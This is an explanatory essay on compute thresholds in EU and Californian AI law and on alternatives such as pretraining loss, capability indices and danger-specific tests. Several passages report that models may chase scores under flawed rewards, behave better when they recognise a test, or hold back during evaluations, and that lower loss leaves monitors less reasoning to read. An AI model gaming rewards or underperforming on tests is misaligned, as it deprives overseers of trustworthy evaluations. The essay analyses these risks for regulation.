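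In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 and marks no amendment. As of early December, no formal proposal for a different figure appears to have followed.

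Raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would match the American statutes and exempt models like Llama 3.1 405B without their providers having to argue for it. It would also exempt a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was very good at finding software flaws, unless the Commission designated it because of its capabilities.

### A presumption or a fixed rule

A presumption works better than a fixed rule when training compute is a poor proxy for capability. If every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations had to meet the obligations, a company whose training run had failed would have to pay for safety evaluations of a model with little capability. And if the Commission could not designate models below the threshold, a dangerous model trained efficiently would be exempt. The EU's procedure can correct both errors without requiring officials to examine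 every model, because the threshold alone is enough to decide most cases.

It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the provider, which knows how it trained the model, how the model scored and where it fails. The Commission would have to obtain all this through requests for information. Providers can easily supply the evidence for a strong case, and they can't help a weak one by staying silent.

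This flexibility leaves providers uncertain. A company that plans to train a model for European languages with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, for example, has to forecast before it starts how the model will compare with rivals that nobody has released yet. The guidelines do not define the "most advanced models", which could be the best three or the best thirty. The company therefore has to budget for the full set of duties, and a decision in its favour may come after it has spent much of the money. Staying just below the threshold would not remove the doubt entirely, since the Commission could still designate the model.

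Any open standard causes some uncertainty of this kind, and under a fixed rule the same company would have to meet the duties with no chance of exemption. The objection becomes more serious as the threshold gets older. Article 52 describes a successful rebuttal as exceptional, which makes sense only if most models above 10^25 are close to the frontier. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the figure within months, and many of them will not be among the leaders. If their providers all contest the presumption, the Commission will have to compare models case by case, which the threshold was supposed to avoid. If few do, because the procedure is slow and the standard of proof is high, the presumption will work much like a fixed rule.

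## Whom a training-compute threshold catches and whom it misses

The American and European rules both assume that training compute roughly identifies the models that worry lawmakers. Evidence on whether it does has improved since 2025. Researchers have forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, were below 10^26.

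### The case for counting operations

A company that reserves 20,000 chips for 90 days can calculate its training compute before the run starts. With the chip speed and utilisation from the European Commission's guidelines, the total is about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold and below the American one. A compute threshold is therefore simple to apply and can be applied early, two of the qualities that California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* favours in a definition.

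More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, which is why Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, calls compute a useful proxy in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that time, at least 324 known models had probably used more than 10^23 operations in training, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI's figures for April 2025, when about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26. A regulator using a threshold of 10^25 could therefore have set aside about nine in ten of the general-purpose models without examining them.

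Defenders of the threshold describe it as a first filter, not a measure of risk. Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and in the EU the Commission can examine a model's abilities after the compute threshold flags it. A crude filter can still be useful if officials can handle the number of models above it and few dangerous models fall below it.

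### How many models will pass

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers will have released above each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Available in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They began with the total compute for all AI work and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. The growth rate is a weighted average of 3.4, estimated from chip supply and spending, and 6.3, estimated from the growth of past training runs, and they admit that the weights are subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example,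 about 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

Epoch AI used a different method a month later, starting from investment in the largest training run. Its median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those two points would give roughly 120 at the start of 2029, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Epoch AI's range is wide, from 10 to 80 models for 2027 alone. It counts each large training run once, so a regulator who counted every released version would have a longer list. For example, DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model.

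Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. But they also include some models that will never be on the European market, and others, such as video generators, that may not be general-purpose.

Whether a long list is over-inclusive depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant for the leading models, most of the 165 models will be too far behind by 2028 to belong on the list. If it is meant for dangerous models, many may belong there, because a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with as many in 2024. Either way, regulators will need enough staff to deal with several times as many models as in 2025.

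### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it will catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35 and no upward trend.

A simplified version of their model shows why the number stays level. Suppose that the year's largest run takes a share s of all training compute. Suppose also that models up to half its size together take half of the compute, models up to a tenth of its size take a tenth, and so on. The number of models released above a threshold X is then approximately

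n ≈ (1 / s) × ln(L / X)

where L is the compute of the largest run. With a relative threshold, L / X is always 10, so the count depends only on s. With a fixed threshold, L / X grows every year. The table takes s as 15%, the share that Google's Minerva had in 2022, and lets the largest run grow fourfold a year.

| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
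|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^26 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 34 | 15 |

A relative threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it suits only a rule meant to cover the leading models. For example, it might cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in year 1. If the threshold rises to 4 × 10^25 in year 2, a new model trained with the same compute as the first falls outside the category, although it can do just as much harm. Developers would also find the threshold hard to apply, because a single run by a rival could raise it for everyone, and companies usually keep the size of their largest runs secret.

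### Ability that the total does not show

Models can also become dangerous without passing the threshold, partly because training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

Distillation can reduce the total much faster. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It then uses this model to generate a trillion tokens of text, at two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^24 operations. Training a model a tenth of the size on that text takes another 3 × 10^23. Even counting the operations used to generate the text, the small model's total is 1.3 × 10^24, less than 1% of the large model's. The small model may come close to the large one on the tasks that the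 text covers, though it will not match it on everything.

California and the EU already count the operations a developer uses for reinforcement learning, but the total doesn't show which operations improved the model most. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The timing doesn't prove that these caused the faster growth, but it is what one would expect if some operations had begun to improve models more than others.

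Reasoning models also use much more compute while answering, which training totals don't include. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 500-token reply and 4 × 10^17 to write a million tokens of reasoning. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short reply gets wrong. Someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software can also run the model a thousand times and keep the one attack that works. The model's capabilities therefore depend partly on the user's budget, which the developer doesn't know when counting training operations.

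### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people generally overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. He and his colleague Jared Kaplan had led the 2020 study behind the estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and that many took considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

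IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives McCandlish's explanation that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He said progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June, Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed it trained its models more efficiently, and he considered the greater effect on Anthropic reasonable.

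McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the intrusion at Hugging Face outside the rules. But lowering the threshold would not broaden SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in an article that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any single model, even if nothing restricted the pace of its research. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training text.

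A single training run may account for only a small part of an AI company's compute spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, or about 1% of that quarter's bill. The bill also covers serving customers, so it isn't a research budget. But a company can spend this much on compute and still train models that fall below the statutory threshold.

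McCandlish did not name the models below 10^26 or give a figure for any of them. "Considerably less" could mean 5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, or 8 × 10^24, which is below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum thread, reports that he later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It is less clear whether they include the compute other models used to generate training text. The disclosure also covers only released models, and Anthropic had at least three unreleased ones between August and November.

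"Most" allows for exceptions, which may well be the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful lines, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He puts the earlier Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that threshold. These are inferences from McCandlish's wording and Nesov's estimates of hardware and prices, not figures from Anthropic.

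If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the law's requirement to publish information about each new frontier model would not apply to an Opus model below the threshold, however capable it was. A competitor whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the law. The disclosure therefore shows a large gap in the law's coverage of models and, so far, a smaller one in its coverage of companies.

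A threshold of 10^25 would close part of the gap, though perhaps not for long. If efficiency tripled every year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of gains. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts suggest that it would catch about twice as many models by the end of 2028 as a threshold of 10^26. Those forecasts are now less certain, because outsiders overestimated the compute used to train Claude and may have made the same mistake with other companies' models.

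BackslashN thinks the news is worse for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a secret project might not need a large cluster. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He estimates that the latest methods triple the value of each operation. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a rival using those methods would still need about 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors.

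### Pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also discussed a measure that takes better algorithms into account. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Lower is better. Researchers also call this figure log-perplexity.

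In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. He thinks most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one process, learning to predict a vast body of data. Loss tracks that process in a single number. It has remained informative as models have outgrown one benchmark after another, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

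Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a monitoring method to succeed reading models' written reasoning. He expected new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 and an unreleased model at 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 early in 2027.

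In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's losses and explained why he would not base a limit on them alone. His first objection is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The next table gives figures from his article, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

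| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

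The two companies' loss figures are not comparable, because each company measured its own models on its own text and they divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI used part of its codebase. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If a word adds 1.2 to the total loss as a single token, splitting it into three lowers the average to 0.4, even though the model predicts the word no better. Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but somebody would have to keep that text secret or it would end up in the training data.

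Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the training program shrinks its adjustments near the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective alongside prediction. Neither change has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, worries most about this objection because the measure would work only among companies that respected the spirit of the agreement.

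His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan compared four recent models that had gone through the later stages of training together. In automated tests, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. He took this as a sign that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better because it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence suggestive, but Mowshowitz thinks he still takes the scores too seriously.

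Pachocki wants to limit pretraining because, as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the people who monitor them less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither has shown which effect is larger. Both agree that loss reflects a model's abilities better than training compute does, because loss also falls when algorithms improve.

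### Benchmark indices

A capability index measures the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, of which Anthropic uses its own version. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

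1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a how steeply scores rise with ability. This is the same curve that lenders use in logistic regression. A model that gets half the answers right has an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers estimate all these numbers together from whatever results exist, so two models can receive comparable scores without taking all the same tests.

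That matters because benchmarks become obsolete. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a different index and lists more than a dozen tests that the index no longer uses, including some that were hard for the best models in 2025. A statute that named a benchmark would soon be useless. One that named an index would last longer, but whoever maintained the index could change which models the law covers by replacing a few tests.

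Anyone with access to a model can run the benchmarks, though the result depends on the conditions. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so even its own comparison isn't quite like for like. Companies normally try to inflate their scores, for example by training on similar questions, but under a legal threshold some would want low scores. Kaplan argues that a low score is harder to fake than a high loss, because the company must either weaken a product it wants to sell or lie about the results, and an auditor may catch the lie. But a company could test the model with little time to reason and few tools, then sell it with more of both.

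An index also has the weakness of averaging over many skills, so a model that is excellent at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score. Governor Newsom had this worry about small, specialised models.

### Tests for particular dangers

Tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping an amateur make a weapon, come closest to measuring the risks the rules address. They can also catch a specialised model that an index would miss. But evaluators can run them only on a trained model, and a low result may mean they didn't try hard enough. Someone who later gives the same model better tools may get much better results.

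Good tests also have an upper limit on what they can measure. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. If a rule applied only to models that could work for 40 hours or more, this result could not show whether the model was covered.

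Developers mostly run these tests themselves and have an obvious interest in finding little risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Outside evaluators would make it harder to present weak tests as evidence of safety, but they can't fully correct for a model that recognises a test and holds back.

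| Measure | When a figure is available | Who can measure it | How a developer could lower its apparent ability or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Distil from a larger model, or choose a favourable way of counting |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured after the first stage | The developer, or an evaluator with a secret shared text | Alter the end of pretraining or add another objective |
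| Capability index | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Test with fewer tools or less time to reason |
| Tests for specific dangers | After training, and again when the tools change | Specialists with close access to the model | Use easy tests or make little effort to draw out the ability |

### Using compute to decide whom to test

The best measures of danger become available last, so replacing compute with any one of them would leave a company unsure whether the threshold covers it when it commits the money. Kaplan would combine the measures, with loss as an early warning. After training, a company would add a capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research, to give evaluators time to work. Lorica likewise wants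 more attention to how much of the development AI does and whether people can still monitor it.

Kaplan's proposal is for pacing development, but a legislature could use a similar sequence to decide which models a statute covers. A company that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations might only have to let evaluators test it, and heavier duties would depend on the results. A low threshold would then be easier to defend, because the developer of a harmless model would face some testing instead of a full compliance programme. Officials would have a harder job, since they would have to arrange tests for perhaps 165 models by the end of 2028.

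Even then, nobody would have to test a small model trained on gene sequences. President Biden's executive order covered such models through a separate threshold for models trained on biological data.
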